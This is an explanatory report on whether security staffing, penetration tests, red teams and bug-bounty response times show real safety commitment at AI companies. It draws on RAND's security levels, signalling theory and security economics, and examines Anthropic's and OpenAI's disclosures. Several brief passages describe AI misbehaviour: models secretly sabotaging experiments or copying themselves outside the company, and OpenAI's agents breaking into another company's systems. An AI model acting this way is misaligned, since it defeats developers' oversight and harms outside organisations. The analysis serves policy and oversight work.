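# Security staffing, penetration tests and bug bounties as signs of safety investment at AI companies

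## What security work at an AI company protects and how outsiders try to measure it

Security work at an artificial intelligence (AI) company protects its models, data and computers from thieves, spies and dishonest employees. A failure can harm people well beyond the company, because someone who steals a powerful model can use it against anyone. Regulators, investors and researchers therefore look for signs of how seriously a company takes security. They mostly have access to measures of effort, such as how many people work on security, which outside testers the company hires, how hard its own attack teams work and how fast it fixes flaws reported by outsiders. These measures are hard to interpret, mainly because they measure a company's effort much better than they measure whether its models and data are safe.

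### What there is to steal

The most valuable single object to protect is the set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The standard reference on guarding them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. RAND chose the weights because they condense everything that went into training, including a reported $78 million of computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, and RAND estimated at the time that running the stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral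 in January 2024.

Security work also protects training code and research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a lead in methods is very valuable. A thief who steals a weights file gets one working model, while a thief who steals a training method can improve every model they build afterwards, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods are also far harder to guard, because an employee can reveal an idea in casual conversation, while weights run to terabytes and can be kept on a few monitored servers.

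A company also has to protect its users' data, the systems its researchers use, and its unreleased models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds models' inputs and outputs, because an attacker can poison the inputs to plant a hidden flaw or collect the outputs to train an imitation. Unreleased models can be the most sensitive, and a company has to guard them well before any customer uses them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. It lists Mythos among the systems that their makers considered too consequential to release without tight restrictions.

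The people who might want these things include criminals seeking money, rivals seeking a shortcut, and intelligence services that can keep trying for years. Employees can take them without breaking in, and the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Thiergart and colleagues add a less familiar threat, which is that the company's own AI models might sabotage research or copy themselves outside the company. They class this as a form of insider threat, though their first draft contains no defences specific to it.

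### RAND's five security levels

Calling a company "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is based on how capable an attacker the protection of a model's weights can withstand. RAND measured that capability by the attacker's people, time and money.

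| Level | Size of the operation | Example of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who fires the same known attack at thousands of targets |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for an easy victim |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A disgruntled researcher who already has a login |
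| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation |
| SL5 | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | A leading power pursuing one of its few top-priority targets |

For each level, RAND also listed benchmark measures that experts considered roughly the minimum. At SL1 these are ordinary good practice, such as a second login factor and basic staff training. SL3 requires a company to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights and to make them work through software that resists copying. SL5 requires it to keep weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of defence. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also described that level more cautiously, writing that a system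 at the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the best-resourced states. A claim to have reached SL2 therefore has much more expert agreement behind it than a claim to have reached SL4.

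The levels also explain why a company's total security spending can mislead. RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, in nine categories ranging from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and warned that extra investment against one category does not make up for a gap in another. A company could double its budget for network monitoring and remain just as vulnerable to a bribed engineer. Similarly, securing most machines does not protect the weights if a forgotten copy is on a poorly guarded one.

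RAND reissued the report in June 2024 with acknowledgements, corrected formatting and an addition to one appendix, and listed no change to the levels. Two larger developments came in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original scale WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at once, so a company statement that says only "SL3" no longer makes clear what the level covers. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from the AI companies themselves. It assumes the same top category of attacker as RAND but aims to prevent tampering and loss of service as well as theft. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

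Where companies stand on the scale is mostly guesswork. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but said that nobody states this publicly. If the estimate was right, it is concerning, because RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats at all.

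A company whose defenses stay the same may also fall on the scale as AI strengthens attackers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each of a set of hacking exercises in under an hour with little guidance, at a total cost of less than $20. Human participants had mostly struggled with the same exercises in earlier work, even with AI assistance. Exercises are easier than attacking a defended company, so the result does not show that hobbyists can now match organized criminals, but it does make a budget of $1,000 a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Nevo, who led the work on the original scale, likewise expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

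### Company security, model safeguards and alignment

Everything so far concerns company security, which keeps unauthorised people away from the company's systems and assets. Public discussion often confuses it with model safeguards and alignment. Model safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks that stop people from getting dangerous help from a model they are allowed to use. Alignment is the degree to which the model pursues the goals its developers intended, including when nobody is attacking or misusing it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where they ask auditors to treat information security, intentional misuse and unintended model behaviour as separate categories of risk.

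Suppose a company keeps its weights on isolated servers that no spy can reach, but its public chatbot will explain to any paying customer how to break into a hospital's network. The company has excellent company security but poor safeguards. RAND's levels would not measure this problem, because RAND left misuse through legitimate access outside its scope.

Even if the chatbot refuses every such request, its safeguards depend on the company keeping the model's weights secure. A contractor who stole the weights could run the model on private machines, without the company's filters and account checks, and retrain it until it stopped refusing.

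Alignment can fail even when security and misuse prevention hold. A model that works inside the company as a research assistant might secretly sabotage the experiments it is told to run, with no intruder or malicious user involved. A physical limit on how much data can leave the room obstructs both a spy and a model trying to copy itself out, and Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against the two threats to overlap substantially. But a bigger security team is weak evidence that a company's models behave well. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of lawsuits that accuse OpenAI and Google of harm through chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to hurt themselves. If the claims are true, that harm happened in ordinary use.

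### The four measures

The simplest measure is the security staff share, which is the number of people working on security divided by the number of all employees, with a stated definition of both. The definition matters because a company that counts the people who build chatbot filters will report a larger share than one that counts only those who defend its networks.

In a penetration test, a company hires experts to try to break into its systems within an agreed scope, which lists the systems and methods the test covers. If the servers that hold the model weights are out of scope, a clean result is no evidence that they are secure.

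A security red team imitates a real attacker against its own company, over a long period and with few limits on method. It might send fake emails to staff, try the office doors and wait weeks before touching anything valuable. AI companies also do model red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. The two need different skills and protect against different harms, so a company's figure for "red-team hours" is hard to interpret unless the company says which it means.

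The last measure is how a company responds to flaws that outsiders report. Many of these reports come through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws within a published scope. Time to first response is measured from the report to the company's first human reply, and time to fix is measured from the report to a working repair. A company can reply within an hour and still take six months to fix the flaw.

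The study of organisations has long distinguished between input, process and outcome measures. An input measure counts resources spent, such as staff or money. A process measure describes how often, how widely or how fast the work is done. An outcome measure shows what the resources achieved, such as attacks stopped or breaches suffered. Staff share is an input, as are the fees for a penetration test, the salaries of a red team and the money set aside for bounties. The number of tests in a year, the breadth of their scope, the length of a red-team campaign and the two response times all describe process. None of the four, in the form outsiders usually see, is an outcome measure. The closest would be the result of a test or campaign, which would show whether the hired attackers reached the weights and whether anyone noticed them on the way.

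RAND's benchmarks include versions of all four measures, which gives some idea of what each is worth. Outside reviews and bug bounties appear at SL2, alongside email security and locked offices, so a company that has them has done what the experts expect of a defence against freelance hackers. SL3 adds continuous penetration testing and an elite outside red team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. In 2024 RAND listed outside red-teaming that realistically simulates the relevant attackers among its urgent priorities, none of which frontier companies had yet fully put in place. The overview of the benchmarks gives no security headcount at any level. Instead, it lists qualities that a staff share doesn't measure: qualified people who are always available at SL2, experience with persistent, well-resourced intruders at SL3, and a team with the power to refuse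 compromises on security at SL4.

Outsiders rely on inputs such as staffing because companies keep confidential the information that would show real protection, such as how far a red team got. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this secrecy is legitimate. Publishing some of this information, such as an unrepaired route to the model weights, would help attackers.

Outsiders measure even the inputs incompletely. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including bug bounties, but no indicator is named for security staff or for penetration tests of the company. An input can still inform observers if it is a costly signal, meaning an action that a less committed company would find too expensive to copy.

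## When spending on security shows commitment to safety

Suppose a company announces that it has doubled its security team, and an observer concludes that it is committed to safety. Commitment here means a willingness to give up some profit to protect people outside the company. The observer's conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Outsiders can observe the security effort, or at least a reliable measure of it.
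2. The effort uses up real resources, such as money, skilled staff or research time.
3. The effort costs a less committed company more than a committed one, or gains it less.
4. The effort serves the public's safety as well as the company's own interest.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, the announcement could be true and the new staff expensive, but the company might have hired them only to protect its profits.

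### How a costly signal works

The premise about unequal costs comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which deals with employers who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Spence distinguished indices, such as age, which an applicant cannot change, from signals, such as education, which an applicant can change at some cost. For an AI company, a past breach is an index and the size of the security team is a signal.

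In his main example, one type of worker is worth 1 to the employer and the other type is worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but y units of it cost the more productive workers y/2 and the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive workers get it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any threshold between 1 and 2. At 1.5, a less productive worker would end up with 0.5 by getting the education and a more productive worker with 1.25, while either would end up with 1 by skipping it. The employer can then identify every worker's type from their education.

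Spence showed that education could never be informative in a stable market if it cost everyone the same. It can also be uninformative when the costs differ. Suppose half the workers are of each type, and the employer pays the average value, 1.5, to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. The less productive workers end up with 1.1 by getting the education, more than the 1 they would get without it, so everybody gets it and the employer learns nothing. Nobody gains by skipping it, so the useless requirement can last indefinitely.

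Some security practices may already be too common to help an observer tell AI companies apart. Every serious company might run a bug bounty, for example, because not having one would look negligent. The bounties may still make each company safer, whereas education in Spence's example doesn't make workers more productive.

Unlike observers of AI companies, Spence's employer also eventually finds out how productive each worker was and can correct his beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025 (the cases that RAND counted were leaks). This could be because the companies' defences were excellent, because nobody had tried very hard, or because the thieves had gone unnoticed. A mistaken belief that big security teams mean safe models could therefore survive for years.

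AI companies are easier to judge than job applicants in another respect. Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but a handful of AI companies deal with the same regulators and large customers year after year. A company caught exaggerating its security effort would be trusted less in later dealings.

### What outsiders can see, and what it costs

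Companies publish little about their security, so outsiders have trouble judging how much they invest in it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers publicly commit to securing their weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, so silence is only weak evidence of carelessness. Even when a company publishes a number, as Anthropic has for its security staffing, outsiders usually have to trust the company's own count.

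Promising safety costs a company much less than employing security staff. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following through. It suggests looking at a wider range of signals, including "natural" ones that organisations give off in the course of ordinary business. A steady run of job adverts for security engineers might be one. Companies give up something real when they pay salaries and when their researchers lose hours working through restrictive software, whereas a bug bounty with a very large top prize costs almost nothing until somebody wins it.

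It's less obvious why these measures should be a greater burden on an uncommitted company. A security engineer's salary is the same wherever the engineer works, and a rich company may barely notice it. The difference has to come from how much each company values the result or minds the side effects. A rule that keeps most researchers from accessing the model weights slows everybody's work, but it hurts a company racing to release its next model more than one that is prepared to wait. Looking only at budgets would therefore be a mistake, because restrictions that slow a company's own research may better distinguish committed companies from uncommitted ones.

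### How much security a company should buy for itself

Before deciding whether a company spends more than its own interest requires, an observer needs some idea of how much that interest justifies. The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a company with information to protect. An attack comes with some probability, and L is that probability multiplied by what a successful attack would cost the company. Without further spending, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability, so the company's expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v). The net benefit of the spending is the reduction in expected loss minus its cost:

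net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar helps, but helps less than the one before, and that no finite budget buys perfect security. They then work out the best spend for particular curves. One family of curves is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β describe how productive security spending is. For this family, the best spend is

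z\* = [(vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

or zero where that comes out negative. For this family and one other, they proved that the best spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. This is a ceiling, and the best spend is often much lower. When β is 1, it never exceeds 25%.

The 37% figure assumes that extra security has no fixed costs, but an isolated network for model weights costs a great deal before it protects anything. Gordon and Loeb also left open whether the bound holds for other curves, and under slightly looser assumptions the best amount to spend can approach the whole expected loss. So spending half its expected loss on security doesn't prove that a company cares about harm to others.

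### Why the same company spends too little for everyone else

In an invented example, β is 1, v is 0.5, α is 1 per million dollars, and an attack is certain. The probability of a breach is then 0.5/(z + 1), with z in millions. If a breach would cost the company $100 million, its best spend is √50 − 1, or about $6.1 million. If the same breach would cost society $1 billion, including the company's own loss, the best spend for society is √500 − 1, or about $21.4 million.

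| | At the company's best spend | At society's best spend |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $6.1 million | $21.4 million |
| Probability of a breach | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Company's expected loss | $7.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Society's expected loss | $70.7 million | $22.4 million |

Raising security spending from the level that is best for the company to the level that is best for society costs another $15.3 million and reduces society's expected loss by about $48 million, so it is clearly worthwhile for society. But only about $4.8 million of that saving goes to the company, which would end up about $10.5 million worse off. A company that correctly calculates how to maximise profit therefore stops at $6.1 million, where one more dollar of security would save the company one dollar and society ten.

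Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities may lead private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity, and that this can be rational for them. Moore, in *Introducing the Economics of Cybersecurity*, argues that systems often fail because the organisations defending them do not bear the full costs of failure. Moore gives the example of critical infrastructure companies that connected their control systems to the internet to save money in the short term.

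Stolen model weights fit this pattern. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists both damage to the developer's business and systematic abuse as dangers. The developer would lose sales, but a hospital that criminals attacked with the stolen model would bear most of its own losses.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar problem with safety training, which reduces accidents such as toxic or unqualified answers. In Tsoy's economic model, a provider that sells its AI model to competing firms may invest too little in this training because its fees don't capture all of the benefit. The equation for accident costs has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's breach curves, although Tsoy studies model behaviour rather than theft.

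Neither paper covers catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb say their model is not meant for national or public assets, or for losses so large that nobody would treat them as an ordinary gamble. To avoid such a loss, a cautious society would spend more than the amount given by the formula. For the most dangerous models, the shortfall could therefore be larger than in the example.

Externalities can also raise security spending. If a thief wants any leading model and picks the easiest target, one company's new defences may just send the thief to a rival. The company gets the full benefit of avoiding the theft, but society gets much less, and in an extreme case companies could spend too much on outdoing each other. Underinvestment is more plausible where defences stop attackers altogether, or where companies share what they learn.

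Inadequate security does not prove that a company lacks commitment to safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that private companies may lack the resources or information to protect their models adequately on their own. A company could be strongly committed to protecting the public and still fail to secure its models against a foreign intelligence service.

### Why a bigger budget can mean weaker security

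The model also implies that ranking companies by new security spending can put the less secure one first. Suppose two companies each stand to lose $100 million, with α and β as before, but one starts with a vulnerability of 0.8 and the other with 0.1. Under the formula, the first should spend $7.9 million and the second $2.2 million. After that spending, the first still has an 8.9% chance of a breach, compared with 3.2% for the second.

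A small budget is just as ambiguous, because a company might spend little on protecting something that is already safe or something it has given up on protecting. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves, S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), the best spend first rises with vulnerability and then falls, because very exposed information becomes too expensive to protect. With one set of numbers, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Their example is a firm's plan to sell part of its business. So many people may know about the plan that monitoring them all is not worth the money. Research ideas at an AI company could be similar.

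### The self-interest objection

Sceptics can object that security spending is no evidence of commitment to safety, because model weights are trade secrets that any profit-seeking company would guard. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, says that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor who obtained it could offer it at negligible marginal cost. Spence described the general problem using education, which might stop working as a signal if it were so productive relative to its cost that everyone invested heavily in it.

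The objection is right about most security spending, but spending beyond the private optimum, the amount that maximizes the company's own profits, is evidence of commitment to safety. In the worked example, an observer learns nothing about commitment from the first $6.1 million. A purely self-interested company would not spend the next $15.3 million, because doing so would leave it $10.5 million worse off, but a company that counted society's losses as its own would.

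Even this excess is informative only while the reward for looking committed is small. Suppose a government offers a contract worth $50 million in profit to any company that spends $21.4 million on security. A self-interested company would spend the money, because it would lose $10.5 million on the security but gain $50 million from the contract. To keep such companies out, the government would have to require about $62 million of spending. A company that counted society's losses would still accept that requirement, but it would be paying far more than the extra protection was worth, just as Spence's better workers might have to buy more education than they would like.

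A harder problem for the reply is that outsiders don't know a company's private optimum, the amount it should spend on security for its own sake. With the same curve, that amount is $4 million for a company with $50 million at stake and about $13.1 million for one with $400 million at stake. A $10 million budget would be above the optimum for the first company and below it for the second.

The potential losses from model theft can also change quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training costs level off while the computing needed to run models grows a hundredfold. A thief would save the cost of training, which has been falling about fourfold a year for a model of given ability, but would still have to pay the much larger running costs. The commercial loss from theft might then be far smaller than *CloakLM* suggests. The harm to the public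 might shrink too, since few criminals could afford to run the model at scale, though a state still could.

Tsoy finds that competing firms that use a provider's model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, even though each firm is maximising its own. Spending that looks excessive to the rest of an industry may therefore result from ordinary competition.

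### What could reveal spending beyond self-interest

The most direct evidence would be the company's own reasoning. An auditor with access to budget papers could check which losses the company counted when it decided how much to spend. If it counted only lost sales, legal costs and damage to its reputation, it was looking for its private optimum. If it also counted harm to strangers, and approved measures that those private losses alone could not justify, the auditor would have found spending above that optimum.

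Without that access, outsiders can look at how well a company guards assets whose theft would hurt the public much more than the company. A retired model that no longer earns money could still help someone write malicious software, as could an internal version trained without safeguards that the company never meant to sell. A company that guards these as heavily as its best-selling product is probably spending more than commercial interest requires, although it may also fear embarrassment or lawsuits.

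Giving up business for the sake of security is another possible sign of commitment. A company might delay a profitable release until its defences reach a stated level, or refuse to put its model weights in a customer's data centre that it considers insecure. Observers would have to rule out other reasons for a delay, such as a shortage of chips or an unfinished product. The evidence is stronger if the company named the security condition in advance and kept to it even when a competitor released first.

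Helping competitors is also hard to explain as simple self-interest. A company that shares a new defence or warns rivals about a method of attack gives up a possible advantage and protects people from thefts at other companies. It may still benefit, since a scandal at one AI company can bring regulation for all of them.

### What happens once people reward the measure

Goodhart's law is usually put as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a company pays its security managers a bonus for each flaw they repair. They would earn more by repairing 1,000 minor flaws on office laptops than by repairing one difficult flaw on the server that holds the model weights, even though the laptop repairs would leave the weights as exposed as before.

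When investors or regulators reward measures of security investment, a company can improve its numbers without doing more security work. It can raise the share of its employees who work on security by giving existing engineers new job titles, or by outsourcing customer support, which shrinks its total headcount. If outsiders count penetration tests, it can buy several small ones with narrow scopes. If they reward clean results, it can leave its weakest systems out of scope or hire testers known for finding little.

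A red team can easily accumulate hours by repeating familiar exercises, and a manager who wants good results may steer it away from routes that would embarrass the company. Staff can also improve the time to first response by sending a one-line reply to every report without examining the flaw. They can shorten the time to fix by blocking only the exact method in the report while leaving the underlying weakness, or by rejecting difficult reports as out of scope, which excludes them from the average.

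These measures are probably harder to manipulate when someone outside the company controls part of the record. For example, a researcher can publish the dates on which they reported a flaw and received a reply, or a tester can help set the scope of the test. Manipulation is easiest when the company decides what counts, does the counting and publishes only the total.

Rewarding companies for a security measure can still make them safer, even as the measure becomes less useful for judging their motives. If customers insist on a serious penetration test, a company that cares only about sales will pay for one and may fix what the testers find. A regulator who mainly wants better protection might welcome that, but the test would be less help to an investor trying to work out which company would protect the public without pressure from customers.

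## Security staff as a share of the workforce

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic expected one of its security standards to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". RAND's overview of its security benchmarks gives no headcount at any level, so Anthropic's range gives outsiders a figure to compare a company with, although Anthropic published no calculation behind it.

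The standard is part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could, for example, significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or chemical weapon. The security half of ASL-3 is meant to protect model weights from most thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that specifically target the company, so the 5–10% range is not an estimate of the staff needed to stop them.

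The same sentence appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), but the later version required protection against fewer insiders. Version 2.1 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded every insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights, on the grounds that these employees were few and had little effect on the risk. The expected staff share stayed the same, which suggests that it was a rule of thumb rather than a total of the people needed for each task.

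### Anthropic's report of 5.2%

Anthropic reported its actual share later in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gave the figure as 5.2% and described this as "fulfilling this commitment to resourcing".

It is hard to know whom the 5.2% includes, because Anthropic describes the group inconsistently and doesn't define "security-adjacent" anywhere in the report. The policy referred to employees "dedicated to" security and security-adjacent work. The report describes that standard as 5–10% of employees being dedicated to security, without mentioning adjacent work, but then counts everyone who works "on security and security-adjacent roles". A summary table in the same report lists security staffing as 5.2%, again without mentioning adjacent roles.

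The definition matters because 5.2% is close to the bottom of the range. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% would be 52 employees, and reclassifying three of them would bring the share below 5%.

The share also seems to have fallen to 5.2%. In May 2024, Anthropic said that around 8% of its employees were working on "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected the proportion to grow. Either the prediction was wrong or the two figures counted different kinds of staff. Even if they counted the same kinds, the security team would still have grown if the whole workforce grew by more than 54% over the year, which is quite possible for a young company with a successful product.

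Anthropic still had security work to do when it reached the staffing range, and the staffing figure alone didn't show what it had done or what remained. In the same report, Anthropic described some of its more than 100 new controls, but said it still had to resolve exceptions to its controls and ways around them. It called its limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights "preliminary".

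### What replaced the figure

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The contents list of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows that the company dropped the section on the ASL-3 security standard, which had contained the staffing estimate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains no staffing percentage.

Anthropic's general explanation is that specific lists of required controls had proved "overly rigid" for future AI capabilities. It now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its systems. This is a reasonable objection to requiring a particular kind of login or network, since better ones may come along, but a weaker reason to stop publishing the share of staff who work on security, because publishing that figure leaves the company free to choose its methods. The policy's changelog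 doesn't mention the staffing estimate.

Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and a named officer remains responsible for making sure the policy has enough resources. Every three to six months, the company must also publish a Risk Report that describes its security measures. The policy does not require the report to include staff numbers, so outsiders can no longer count on learning whether security staff's share of the workforce has risen or fallen since May 2025.

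Anthropic now publishes goals for its security work instead of its staffing. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, it aims to complete a strong majority of a list of key security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These goals are more closely tied to actual protection than headcount is, and a company can't meet them by changing job titles. However, Anthropic leaves some details out of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and it grades its own progress.

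The roadmap is also easier to revise than a hard commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the rewrite, predicted that some people would be upset about this and replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. For example, Anthropic called the staffing estimate a commitment in May 2025 and removed it nine months later.

### Who counts as security staff

On the day it published the 5–10% range, Anthropic also published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security. They included an in-house team with expertise in persistent, well-resourced hackers, insider risk, incident response and secure design. That team would count as security staff. But the plans also involved buying laptops from vetted manufacturers, keeping every device's software up to date, searching offices for intruders, and building research tools that don't give direct access to model weights. In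 many companies, purchasing, IT, facilities or research engineering staff do this work.

An invented company with 1,000 employees shows how much the definition can change the result:

| Who counts | Full-time equivalents | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 40 security specialists | 40 | 4.0% |
| Also 15 IT staff who update devices and 10 office guards | 65 | 6.5% |
| Also 25 engineers who spend half their time on secure research tools | 77.5 | 7.8% |
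| Also 30 people who build filters against misuse of the chatbot | 107.5 | 10.8% |

The company could report a share below, inside or above Anthropic's range without changing who does what. The 25 engineers also show why the change from "dedicated to" to "work on" could matter. None of them counts under a strict reading of "dedicated", but all 25 do if everyone who works on security counts as a whole person. The last row is the least defensible, because the filters are model safeguards, not company security.

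Contractors complicate the count further. Suppose another company employs 1,000 people, 60 of them in security, and also uses 500 contractors, 20 of whom monitor its networks at night. Security staff make up 6% of employees, but 5.3% of the workforce when all contractors are included. If the company counts the 20 security contractors but leaves out the other 480, it can report 7.8%. A fair figure has to include either all contractors or none.

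It is even less clear how to count staff whom an AI developer shares with a parent company. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba develop AI inside companies that do many other things. Suppose an AI laboratory has 3,000 employees, of whom 30, or 1%, are security staff, and another 150 people in the parent company's security department work full-time on protecting the laboratory. Counting those 150 as both employees and security staff of the laboratory raises the share to 5.7%. Using the parent's overall percentage would be no better, because most of its security staff might be protecting email accounts or online shops. Comparing a company like this with Anthropic requires knowing which parts of the company the shared staff protect.

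An AI company's headcount also leaves out the guards and engineers of any cloud provider it rents computers from, though they protect the building and much of the equipment. When the company builds its own data centres, it has to take over some of that work. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform, because it was building more of its own facilities. If its security share rises as a result, part of the increase will reflect work that another company's staff used to do.

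### Why growth makes the share misleading

A company with 80 security staff among 1,000 employees has a share of 8%. One with 200 among 5,000 has a share of 4%, but its team is two and a half times as large. Which is better protected depends partly on what the extra employees do. Some security work, such as designing and monitoring a single isolated network that holds the company's model weights, is much the same at any company size. Other work grows with the workforce, since every new employee has a laptop and a password and might fall for a fake email.

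The share can also fall when the security team stays the same size. If the first company keeps its 80 security staff but doubles everyone else, from 920 to 1,840, its share drops from 8% to 4.2%. That would be worrying if the new employees were researchers with access to the model weights, but much less so if they sold subscriptions and had no access to anything sensitive. A company that publishes both the number of security staff and the number of people who can access its weights would tell outsiders more than one that publishes only a percentage.

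The date of the count also matters when a company is growing fast. Suppose a company plans to double its workforce over a year and hires the security staff first. It will look unusually committed to security in January and average in December. A company that hires them last will look less committed than average until late in the year, and will have spent most of that time with too few people protecting a growing number of accounts.

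### Comparisons with other industries

Surveys of corporate security commonly report security staff as a share of the IT department rather than of the whole workforce, and security spending as a share of the IT budget. Comparisons between an AI company and a bank or a hospital can therefore easily be misleading.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 employees, including 1,000 in IT, of whom 80 work in security. Security staff make up 8% of its IT staff and 0.8% of its workforce. An AI company with 1,000 employees might have 600 technical staff, including 52 in security, who make up 8.7% of the technical staff and 5.2% of the workforce. The AI company has the higher security share on both measures, but comparing the bank's 8% of IT staff with the AI company's 5.2% of the workforce would suggest the opposite.

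Budget comparisons have a similar problem. An AI company can spend so much on computing for training that even a generous security budget looks small as a percentage of total spending. If its training costs double next year and its security spending stays the same, that percentage will fall.

Security chiefs who volunteer for a survey may work for companies that take security more seriously than most. Most companies in a cross-industry average also own nothing comparable to model weights. Matching the average would show that an AI company was not unusually negligent, but not that it had enough security staff for the attackers it faces.

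### What OpenAI's disclosures show

OpenAI has described its security measures in some detail, but often without giving staff numbers. SiliconANGLE (July 2025) reported that the company had strengthened its security team and hired Dane Stuckey, formerly head of security at the software company Palantir, as its chief information security officer. The appointment shows that OpenAI wanted experienced leadership, but it does not show how large his team was.

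A change in a small team can matter a great deal without affecting security staff's share of the workforce. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relayed a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had dismissed members of its insider risk team, which tries to keep secrets such as model weights from reaching outsiders. OpenAI confirmed changes to the team, which may have been part of a sensible reorganisation. If a company with 2,000 employees dismissed five insider-risk specialists and hired five network engineers, its security share would stay the same, but it could be much more exposed to a dishonest researcher.

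In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models being monitored. It also said that raising security standards in its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither sacrifice would appear in a staff count. But OpenAI made the changes after its own agents had broken into another company's systems in July, so they may reflect the pressure of that incident as well as a longer-standing commitment.

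### The engineers Anthropic moved in 2026

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

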